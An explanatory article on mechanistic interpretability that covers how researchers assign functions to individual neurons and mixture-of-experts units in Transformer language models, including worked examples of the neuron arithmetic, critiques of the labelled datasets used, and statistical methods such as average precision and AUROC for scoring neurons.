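# Assigning functions to individual neurons and experts in Transformer language models

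## What neurons and experts are, and four meanings of "function"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all current ones are Transformers. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward parts are made up of small units called neurons, and in many recent models the neurons are also grouped into larger blocks called experts. In functional analysis, researchers try to work out what each unit does. For example, a neuron might distinguish the riverside meaning of "bank" from the financial one, and an expert might close brackets in mathematical typesetting. Researchers want these descriptions so they can debug models, find hidden behaviours, and monitor or steer a model through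 its neurons and experts.

### Neurons

A Transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score per token of the vocabulary, and those scores give the prediction. Since every update is an addition, it makes sense to ask what any single part added.

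The feed-forward update, which comes from about two-thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters, splits further. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write it as a sum with one term per neuron, leaving out the bias terms:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(w_in,i · x) w_out,i

Here x is the layer's input, a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Neuron i has input weights w_in,i and an output vector w_out,i. The dot product measures how far x points along the input weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The neuron's only effect is to add its activation times its output vector to the residual stream.

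In a small example, a layer has two neurons and its input x is a vector with two entries. Neuron A has input weights (1, 0) and output vector (0, 2). Neuron B has input weights (1, −3) and output vector (−1, 1). For x = (2, 1), A's activation is 2, while B's dot product is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the layer adds (0, 4), all of it from A. For x = (4, 1), the activations are 4 and 1, and the layer adds (0, 8) + (−1, 1) = (−1, 9). The input changes how much of each output vector enters the sum, but the output vectors are fixed by training. Real layers do this on a larger scale. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in all, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues what happens when each neuron's activation is raised or lowered.

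Most current models use a gated neuron, which has two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the arithmetic for the common SwiGLU variety:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. So the gate controls whether the neuron responds much, and the second factor, the up-projection, can be positive or negative. If the gate's dot product is 3, Swish turns it into 2.86. With an up-projection of 2, the activation is then about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 copies of its output vector. With an up-projection of −2, it subtracts 5.7 copies. If the gate's dot product is −5, Swish gives −0.03 and the neuron contributes almost nothing. When the dot product is only slightly negative,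 the activation is weak and has the opposite sign from the up-projection, because Swish dips below zero, reaching −0.27 at z = −1. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which it is a mistake to ignore this dip and treat Swish as a ReLU.

A gated neuron can therefore have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Some recent work counts the two signs separately and calls them "poles". *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains this usage.

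### Experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N smaller ones, the experts, each made of neurons like those above. A small extra component, the router, gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores ("top-k selection"), and turns their scores into positive weights gᵢ. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the output as

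y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is zero for every expert that the router passed over. A neuron inside an expert thus adds its activation times its output vector times the expert's weight.

With four experts, k = 2 and router scores of 2, 0, 1 and −1, the first and third experts run. Their weights are commonly computed with a softmax, which exponentiates each selected score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving 0.73 and 0.27 here. If the first expert returns (1, 0) and the third returns (0, 10), the layer's output is (0.73, 2.7), and most of it comes from the expert with the smaller weight. This is why Herbst and colleagues do not treat the router's weight as a measure of an expert's activity. A selected expert's output may still be close to zero.

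Expert selection has become much sparser as models have grown. Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer with 512 neurons each, according to its model card, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*. The router picks eight for each token, so 4,096 of the layer's 131,072 routed neurons are active. An additional shared expert processes every token. In Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, according to Moonshot AI's release announcement, *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day").

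The word "expert" can also mean a group of neurons that researchers pick out after training. Zhang and colleagues studied both kinds of expert. The Switch Transformer has experts built in before training, while T5 is an ordinary dense model in which every neuron runs on every token. For T5, they sorted each layer's neurons into groups after training and treated the groups as experts. This doesn't change the model, because the neurons' contributions add up to the same sum however they are grouped. When experts are built in, a router decides during training which tokens each one learns from, so the division into experts helps shape what their neurons learn. Grouping neurons after training can at most reveal organisation that was already there.

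### From the sentiment neuron to key-value memories

The search for functional units in language models began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text step by step and carries a state vector forward. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained one to predict the next byte in a collection of 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one of the 4,096 entries in its state tracked sentiment. A threshold on that entry alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 entries. When they held the entry at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews of the matching tone, though the negative ones sometimes included a positive sentence. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) described units that carry the number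 of a subject, singular or plural, forward to its verb. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied the feed-forward layers of a Transformer. They interpreted a neuron's input weights as a key, which matches some pattern in the text so far, and its output vector as a value, which promotes the tokens likely to come next. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 passages that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

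### Four claims that share one word

"This is a sentiment neuron" can mean that the neuron fires on emotional text, that its activation predicts the sentiment label, that it pushes the model towards emotional words, or that the model could not handle sentiment without it. Each claim needs its own test. A hypothetical neuron in a model that reads both English and computer code shows how widely the results can differ.

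| Claim | Test | Result for the invented neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The unit fires on X | Collect the texts with the highest activations | River banks in English prose, and "import" lines in Python code |
| X is readable from the unit | Predict a label from the activation alone | Separates river banks from money banks in all of 200 test sentences |
| The unit writes Y | Translate the output vector into words | Lowers the scores of "loan" and "account" |
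| The behaviour needs the unit | Switch the unit off and compare the output | "River" remains the top completion; its probability falls from 81% to 80% |

These results are consistent with one another. The neuron also responds to Python code, but the test sentences contain none, so this does not lower its score. It responds to rivers without promoting river words because it suppresses the financial reading of "bank" instead. Removing it barely affects the model because other neurons do much the same thing. The label "river-bank neuron" fits the classification result well enough, but it leaves out the response to code and the suppression of the financial reading, and it makes the neuron seem more important than it is.

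Real neurons show the same gaps. To see what a unit writes, researchers use a lens, a linear map that turns an internal vector into the words it promotes. The simplest is the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix as if the vector came from the last layer. This works badly in early layers, where the model may represent things in different coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the J-lens, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix J that maps it to the last layer. Each layer has its own J, which describes how a small change in that layer's residual stream shifts the final residual stream at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. The J-lens's top-ranked words are those the vector tends, across contexts, to make the model produce now or later.

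*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" by subtracting its output vector. Anyone who put that vector through a lens without checking the sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

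A neuron's output can even oppose the input that makes it fire. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models and found many "depletion neurons", which detect a direction in the residual stream and then remove it. A depletion neuron that fires when the model is about to predict "review" makes "review" less likely. The later layers of the 12 models tend towards depletion neurons, while the early-middle layers contain mostly neurons that strengthen what they detect.

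Geva and colleagues also measured how well neurons' triggers match their outputs. They checked whether the token each output vector promotes most was the one that followed in the neuron's strongest example. It almost never was in the lower ten layers, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The test is strict because it uses one token from one passage per neuron and reads the output vector through the equivalent of a logit lens. The low figure therefore does not show that the other neurons write something unrelated to their triggers, but it does mean that we can't safely infer a neuron's output from its trigger.

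Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a unit by switching the unit off, or replacing its activation with a neutral value, and measuring what changes. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, ran a similar test on the sentiment neuron. They removed it from the features available to a sentiment classifier and retrained the classifier. Accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87% on film-review sentences, and from 92.28% to 91.77% on full-length film reviews. A random set of 100 other neurons usually gave higher accuracy than the sentiment neuron alone, so sentiment could be read from many other neurons too. Because the experiment removed the neuron only from the classifier's input and left the language model intact, it shows whether the classifier needs the neuron, but not whether the language model needs it to write a review.

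The 2019 work on number units ablated the network itself, setting one unit at a time to zero and testing whether the verb still agreed with its subject. Removing the "plural" unit hurt performance even on a mixed collection of sentences. Removing the "singular" unit had no similar effect on that collection, and its role appeared only on sentences built for the purpose. A finding that the model does not need a unit therefore depends on which sentences were tested.

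Steering, which means pushing a unit or direction up and observing the output, is weaker than a test of whether the model needs that unit or direction. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activations along emotion-related directions shifts its sentiment predictions, but cautions that this shows the model is sensitive to those directions, not that it normally relies on them. In an extreme case, the Neuron Persona Library, researchers pushed each neuron of Qwen3-8B in both directions and asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The pushes were 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream vector. Pushes that strong show what a neuron's output vector can do, but they are a poor guide to what the neuron does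 in ordinary text.

### Units that respond to several things

All four claims are easier to state when a unit does only one thing, but many neurons appear to do more. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

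Superposition is the hypothesis that this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept its own overlapping combination of neurons. Polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation of it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Bricken and colleagues show with a toy case that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Their model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model is certain there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Researchers disagree about whether superposition is the right account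 of real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that it was mostly a misreading.

For several years, however, the hypothesis led much of the field to turn from neurons to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction errors, and also penalises the features' total activity so that only a few are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. The features are often easier to describe than the neurons, but they belong to the second network, which an analyst has to train before labelling can start.

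The number of functions a neuron has also depends on which kind of function you count. The "John" neuron in Llama fires on text about password crackers and on text about the Gospels. These look like two unrelated functions, but the neuron writes the same name in both cases.

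## Choosing which functions to look for: word senses, facts and tasks

Before researchers can score a neuron for a function, they have to turn the function into labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues did this for three functions: understanding word meanings (the semantic function), remembering facts (the knowledge function) and performing language tasks (the task function). They divided each one into narrow yes-or-no classifications called sub-functions, such as whether "spring" in a sentence means the metal coil rather than the season. A neuron's predictivity for a sub-function is how well its activation alone separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on how the researchers picked the examples.

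### Turning three functions into 576 datasets

The semantic examples come from OneSeC, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in which one keyword carries a sense label. For each keyword with more than one sense, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random sentences per sense and made a dataset for each pair of senses, which gave 529 datasets in total.

The data for the knowledge function were triples, which are facts written as two entities and a relation between them. True triples came from the Wikidata database, and false ones were made by replacing one of the two entities at random. Each of the 39 sub-functions covers one relation from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikidata facts to Wikipedia text.

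The task function uses seven datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of English classification tasks. They cover the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA), whether two texts mean the same (MRPC and QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). MNLI has three labels, so Zhang and colleagues split it into two yes-or-no tasks, bringing the total to eight sub-functions.

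The examples in this table are invented, but they have the same form as the real ones.

| Function | Sub-functions | Examples in each | "Yes" example | "No" example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 529 | 200 | "The spring in the clock had lost its tension." | "The garden needs little water in spring." |
| Knowledge | 39 | 400 | Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw | Marie Curie, place of birth, Nairobi |
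| Task | 8 | Up to 2,000 | "A warm and funny film." | "A dull and lifeless film." |

The semantic datasets build on *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), in which Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff made two kinds of test from OneSeC. In the easier kind, the "no" sentences lack the keyword, so a neuron passes if it fires on "spring" in any sense. In the harder kind, the "no" sentences contain the same word with a different meaning. In one of their models, Suau and colleagues found good neurons for nearly all the easier tests but for far fewer of the harder ones. Zhang and colleagues used only the harder design.

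### Passing a test without having the function

Using the same keyword on both sides rules out a neuron that merely detects the word. It doesn't rule out one that detects the topic, and OneSeC is especially exposed to this problem because its labels come from topic words in the first place. Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli (2019), in *Just “OneSeC” for Producing Multilingual Sense-Annotated Data*, assumed that a word keeps one meaning throughout a Wikipedia category. To find the meaning of "mouse" in a category, their program collects the category's sentences that contain "mouse" and ranks the words in them by frequency. It then compares this list with a ranked list of typical words for each sense:

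score = ln(n + 1) × [Σ 1/(r₁ + r₂)] / [Σᵢ 1/(2i)]

Here n is the number of words the two lists share, r₁ and r₂ are a shared word's ranks in the two lists, and i runs from 1 to n. In one of their examples, the category's list is "mouse, cat, animal, vehicle, rodent, mice, mammal". It shares six words with the list for the animal, for a score of 1.80, and only "mouse" with the list for the computer device, for a score of 0.69. Every "mouse" in the category therefore gets the animal label.

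A neuron that fires on "rodent" or "mammal" can therefore do well on this sense pair while carrying no information about "mouse". It doesn't have to fire at the keyword, because Zhang and colleagues use the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the sentence. Some labelling errors would also help a neuron that detects the topic instead of the word's sense. If a page in the category "Mechanics" contains the sentence "She joined the laboratory in the spring of 1950", the program wrongly labels "spring" as a metal coil. A neuron that detects physics would score better on this sentence than one that tracks the meaning of "spring".

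The labels are still good enough for their original purpose of training word-sense classifiers. A classifier that Scarlini and colleagues trained on OneSeC scored 69.0 out of 100 on English nouns, against 70.4 for one trained on SemCor, an older collection labelled by hand. Topic usually determines a noun's meaning, so these sentences are weak evidence that a neuron responds to the meaning itself. SemCor is an alternative source of examples, with over 226,000 sense labels according to *SenWiCh* (2025). A simple check on either collection is to replace the keyword with a blank and score the neuron again. If the score hardly changes, the neuron was probably responding to the topic. Researchers can also write pairs of sentences that share a topic but use the keyword in different senses, such as "The mouse on her desk had died, so she buried it" and "The mouse on her desk had died, so she charged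 it".

The knowledge datasets have a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues say only that they replaced entities "randomly", and they don't specify the candidate entities in their appendix. If any entity could come up, some false triples would be absurd, such as "Marie Curie, place of birth, oxygen", and a neuron could separate them from true ones by detecting that oxygen is not a place. If only birthplaces could come up, the false triple might be "Marie Curie, place of birth, Nairobi", which is harder, but a neuron could still use the fact that the two names rarely appear together. "Paris", where Curie lived and worked, would be a much better test of whether the model has the fact. Random replacement can also produce true statements, such as when "French" replaces "English" in "Canada, official language, English".

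Even with good false triples, the test would cover only part of what people mean by knowledge. The input already contains the answer, so the test measures only whether a neuron's activity distinguishes true statements from false ones. Producing the answer to a question is a different task, and a model might use different neurons for it.

GLUE tasks have well-known shortcuts. Many film reviews contain a word like "dull" that reveals the sentiment. The people who wrote contradictions for MNLI often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so detecting negation is enough to classify some examples correctly. In the paraphrase datasets, texts that share most of their words usually mean the same, and few pairs use the same words with different meanings, as in "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". A neuron that detects one of these shortcuts may still matter to the model,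 since the model may rely on the same shortcut. But if the neuron detects negation, "negation neuron" is a better label than "inference neuron".

The sub-functions are also divided very unevenly among the three functions, with word senses making up 92% of them. Zhang and colleagues average within each function, so word senses do not outweigh the other two functions, but one unusual dataset can shift the task average far more than one unusual sense pair can shift the semantic average. Some of the eight tasks are also closely related, since two are halves of MNLI and two others both concern paraphrase.

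Zhang and colleagues call their classification coarse and acknowledge that the functions overlap. For example, judging a film review depends on the meanings of its words. They also say they left out syntax and discourse, among other functions, although CoLA, which they count as a task, largely tests grammar. They suggest that the field may need categories based on the Transformer itself.

### Classes drawn from the model

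Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction. They record what neurons do, or examine their weights, and sort them into classes afterwards.

The simplest classes need only a record of when each neuron fires. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded this for the OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero. They call a neuron dead if it never fired in over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. Many of the live neurons in the first half of the network were token detectors, which respond to between one and five tokens, usually forms of the same word. A token detector fires at least 95% of the times its tokens appear, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its firing. The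 largest model has 5,351 token detectors.

Voita and colleagues also found positional neurons, whose firing depends on a token's position in the text. They identified these by the mutual information between position and firing, which is zero when firing doesn't depend on position, and used a cutoff of 0.05. A neuron that fires at every position in the first half of a text and never in the second has a value of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). One that fires 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second has a value of 0.02, which is below the cutoff. None of Zhang and colleagues' datasets tests for position, but a positional neuron that fires only after the thirtieth token could still predict the labels in one of them if the "yes" sentences happened to be longer.

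Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that reappear each time a model is trained from scratch. They compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design but different random starting weights, and correlated the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in the other four, meaning that their correlation beat a random baseline by more than 0.5. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the term "Rosetta neurons" for units that respond alike across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of universal neurons stay universal at later stages of training.

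To sort the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token "yes" or "no", for example according to whether it contains a digit. It then measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation these labels explain. Neurons in the most common family respond to a single word or piece of a word. Other families respond to a letter of the alphabet, the previous token, the token's position, a topic such as medicine, or a grammatical feature such as the plural, which Zhang and colleagues did not count as a function. Together, these families include only about 1% of the neurons in the medium-sized model and 4% in a smaller one.

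Sorting the same neurons by their output vectors gives different classes. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower them. Partition neurons raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. Gurnee and colleagues found that prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the network, and that suppression neurons outnumber them near the end.

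Testing for word senses would miss both kinds of neuron described in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The first kind, "entropy neurons", have a large effect while favouring no particular token. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. An entropy neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. The vector hardly affects any token's score directly, but it makes the stream larger, so the division shrinks all the scores together. If the scores of three tokens shrink from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the top token falls from 87% to 67% while the ranking stays the same. To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues measured the effect of replacing each neuron's activation with its average. Holding the division constant removed most of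 that effect for some entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The second kind, "token frequency neurons", shift the prediction towards or away from words that are common in general.

Gerstner and Schütze, whose depletion neurons remove the direction they detect, classify every gated neuron by its weights alone. They calculate the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output vector and each of its two sets of input weights. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They treat cosines between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly a right angle, and ignore the sign of the cosine with the gate weights.

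| Output vector compared with the up-projection weights | Also lies along the gate weights | Roughly at right angles to the gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Roughly a right angle | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when its gate detects that a verb should come next. In Llama-3.2-3B, over 80% of the neurons outside the orthogonal-output class are of this type. But about three-quarters of the model's neurons are in the orthogonal-output class, and for these the scheme shows only that the output differs from both inputs. The boundary of the class is also somewhat arbitrary, since Gerstner and Schütze found that many orthogonal-output neurons lean towards enrichment or depletion. In addition, weights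 at right angles do not always represent different concepts. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.7 with (1, 1), so a neuron can use both to check for the same word.

Neuron classes from one type of model may not apply to another. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of OPT's token detectors, which are in the first half of the network, suppress the tokens that activate them. In gated models, however, depletion neurons are mostly near the end.

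A newer taxonomy sorts groups of neurons by their effect on predictions. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction. They grouped neurons that were influential together unusually often into "communities" of at most 128, then ablated each community to check which predictions it supports. They used a language model to assign each community one of 23 labels, based on up to 100 of these predictions with and without the community's neurons.

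The results look very different from a list of senses, facts and tasks. Of the 5,281 communities that received labels, 42.3% complete common phrases or make similar word choices, and 19.5% mostly suppress particular words that would otherwise be too likely. Grammar accounts for only 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the prompts that the labelled communities explain. The class that includes factual recall, arithmetic and copying accounts for 3.7% of communities. No label covers distinguishing between two senses of a word.

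These shares do not cover the whole model. The communities explain at least one layer's contribution for only 10.3% of new prompts. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token position, so they would miss neurons that retrieve a fact earlier in the prompt. They note that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily. They found the groups without using human categories but wrote the list of labels by hand, and they warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

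Two other recent taxonomies are each specific to one kind of model. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds neurons tied to particular languages, mainly in the first and last layers. In models that process both images and text, *NeuPAT* (2026) classes about 45% of neurons as shared between the two, about 20% as tied to language, about 20% as suited to images, and about 15% as a weakly active reserve.

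### What to decide before scoring

Researchers must first decide how broad a function to look for. A neuron may be the best in its layer at separating two senses of "spring" and useless for every other word. That would support a label about "spring", but to call it a word-sense neuron, researchers would need to show that it also separates the senses of many other words, including some they did not use to find it.

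The "no" examples should share everything with the "yes" examples except the function. This requires thinking of the simplest detector that could pass the test and adding examples it would misclassify, including examples of matching length. Grammar is well suited to this because changing a single word can make a sentence ungrammatical. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which can be followed by "have" but not "has". The topic is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The neurons found with this test include some for number and tense, and one that fires before forms of "be" in several languages.

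The number of examples matters because researchers search through thousands of neurons and keep the best. Suppose a layer has 3,000 neurons whose answers are random and independent of each other. If the examples are split evenly between "yes" and "no", the best neuron will get about 62% right with 200 examples, 59% with 400 and 54% with 2,000. A score of 60% would therefore mean little for a sense pair, but a good deal for one of the larger GLUE tasks. Researchers can guard against chance results by choosing the best neuron on one half of the examples and scoring it on the other half.

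Whether an untested function matters depends on the claim. Finding a neuron that tracks sentiment doesn't require a syntax test, but showing that it handles nothing else does, because the same neuron might also track negation or the plural. Untested functions are the most serious problem for claims that a neuron has no function. An entropy neuron could score near chance on all 576 datasets and still change how confident the model is in its predictions.

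## Scoring a neuron by how well its activation predicts a label

With labelled texts in hand, researchers can measure the predictivity of every neuron in a model without training anything, because each neuron serves as a ready-made classifier. They call the "yes" texts positives and the "no" texts negatives. The basic method has four steps:

1. Run each text through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token.
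2. Keep only the highest of these activations, so that every text gets one number, whatever its length.
3. Rank the texts from the highest number to the lowest.
4. Compute the average precision (AP) of the ranking.

To compute AP, go down the ranking and stop at each positive text. At each stop, work out what share of the texts so far are positive. AP is the average of these shares:

AP = (1/P) Σₖ k / rₖ

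Here P is the number of positive texts and rₖ is the rank of the k-th one. Suppose three sentences use "spring" for a metal coil (+) and three use it for the season (−), and sorting them by a neuron's activation gives + + − + − −. The positives are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the AP is 0.917. With all three positives at the top, it would be 1. For the reverse order, − − + − + +, the shares are 1/3, 2/5 and 3/6, and the AP is 0.411.

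The neuron with the reverse order is just as informative, because its low activations indicate a metal coil as reliably as the other neuron's high ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute AP twice, once from the activations and once with their signs flipped, and keep the larger value. Both neurons then score 0.917. Flipping the signs doesn't help with a neuron that responds moderately to the positives and either strongly or hardly at all to the negatives. If 100 positives sit in the middle of the ranking, with 50 negatives above them and 50 below, the AP is about 0.45 in both directions, although two thresholds would separate the texts perfectly.

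Keeping only the highest activation also loses information. The score no longer depends on where in the text the neuron fired, and a long text has more chances than a short one to reach a high value. In gated models, the score may also miss a neuron's most interesting response, because that response can be negative. The "John" neuron in Llama has its effect when its activation is negative, so its highest activation in a text about John the Ripper probably comes from an unrelated token. Researchers can capture negative responses by also scoring the lowest activation in each text.

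Finally, AP depends on the fraction of texts that are positive. An uninformative neuron scores about 0.5 when half the texts are positive and about 0.1 when a tenth are. An AP of 0.6 could therefore be close to chance on one dataset and far above it on another.

### Single units as experts

Suau and colleagues introduced this method and call a unit an "expert" if it scores well on a concept. Their experts are single units, not the blocks of neurons in a mixture-of-experts layer. They computed AP in only one direction. In each Transformer block, they searched the outputs of four linear maps, two from the attention part and two from the feed-forward part, for a total of 414,720 units in GPT2-Large. The map that produces the feed-forward neurons' activations had about 3.5 times as many successes as the first attention map.

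Suau and colleagues count a concept as "acquired" if at least one unit in the model reaches an average precision (AP) of 0.997 on their easier tests, or 0.985 on the harder ones, which contrast two senses of one word. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, acquired 197 of the 1,344 easier concepts and 15 of the 297 harder ones. None of the ten models they tested acquired more than 17 of the harder concepts.

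Suau and colleagues set these thresholds at the values where a model's share of acquired concepts correlated best with its results on standard language benchmarks. The squared correlation averaged 0.833, compared with 0.408 for model size. This is weak evidence that expert units make a model better, because each correlation came from at most five models and the thresholds were chosen to maximise it. The thresholds barely changed when they were set using different subsets of the benchmarks, but the results still came from the same few models.

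Their lists of top units are more persuasive. For each concept, they took the 1% of units with the highest AP and compared the lists, dividing the number of units on both lists by the number on either. Two random lists would score about 0.005. In RoBERTa-Large, the list for "chair" as a piece of furniture scored 0.458 with "table" and 0.361 with "bed". Of the lists for other words, those for "fellow" and "director" overlapped most with the list for "chair" as a professor's position. The units therefore distinguish more than the keyword's spelling, although a topic detector could produce the same pattern.

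Suau and colleagues also tried to steer GPT2-Large using its expert units. They held the activations of the top units for "bird" at levels typical of texts about birds and had the model continue the phrase "Once upon a time". With 40 units held, the text didn't mention birds. With 60, it mentioned an invasion of house sparrows, and with 200 it broke down into repeating the word "bird". These are only sample texts, but they suggest that some units with high scores also influence what the model writes.

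### How far luck can push a score

The luck that inflates accuracy when researchers keep the best of thousands of neurons inflates ranking scores as well. For these, the size of the effect is easiest to calculate with AUROC, a score closely related to AP. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. In the ranking + + − + − −, eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. An uninformative neuron scores 0.5 on average, whatever the mix of texts. With m positives and n negatives, the standard deviation of its score is

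√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 100 positive and 100 negative texts, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to the label has a standard deviation of 0.041 around an average of 0.5. A layer of RoBERTa-base has 3,072 neurons. If their scores were independent, the highest would typically be about 3.55 standard deviations above the average, which is an AUROC of about 0.65. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the highest would be only 0.55. With 100 of each, searching as many units as Suau and colleagues examined in GPT2-Large would raise it to 0.69.

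Luck on this scale can't produce an AP of 0.985, so it doesn't cast doubt on the best experts. It matters a great deal for middling scores, which most of the harder word-sense tests give.

Scoring the chosen neuron on held-out texts removes the inflation only if those texts are independent of the ones used to choose it. If sentences from one Wikipedia page end up in both halves of the data, a neuron that responds to something peculiar to that page will score well on both. If the label is correlated with a topic throughout the collection, a neuron that detects the topic will also score as well on the held-out texts as it did on the first half.

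Splitting 200 texts in two leaves few for each purpose. An alternative is to shuffle the labels at random, repeat the whole search and record the best score, then do this several hundred times. The recorded scores show how high the best score can get by chance with these texts and neurons. Neurons often have similar activations, which reduces the number of independent chances to get a high score. Shuffling accounts for this, unlike the formula above.

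### Trained models against random weights

Zhang and colleagues account for luck in a third way, by running the same search on models with random weights. For each sub-function, they found the highest-scoring neuron in each layer, then averaged these scores over all the sub-functions of a function. They did this in the encoders (the parts that read the input) of T5 and Switch Transformer, and repeated it three times with randomly initialised versions.

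The best neurons in the trained models scored much higher for all three functions than the best neurons in a random network. Both searches covered the same number of neurons and the same texts, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The comparison also guards against labels that are easy to guess from the raw words, because even a random network preserves some information about the words. It does not rule out that a high-scoring neuron merely detects a topic, since models also learn to detect topics in training.

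In the trained models, the best scores for word senses and facts were similar across layers, while those for tasks rose towards the later layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tasks are harder and need the later layers. They did not fine-tune the models, and Switch Transformer's pre-training data did not include the tasks, so training on the tasks can't explain the rise in that model. However, the standard release of T5 was trained on GLUE tasks, and Zhang and colleagues presented the examples in the wording that T5's developers had used, so a high task score in T5 may partly reflect that training.

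Zhang and colleagues next asked whether the same neurons score well on different sub-functions. For each sub-function, they took the top 1% of neurons in each layer and called them sub-functional neurons. The overlap between two sub-functions is the fraction of one's sub-functional neurons that also belong to the other. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, the top 1% is 31 neurons. Two random sets of 31 would share 0.3 neurons on average, an overlap of 0.01. Six shared neurons would give an overlap of 0.19.

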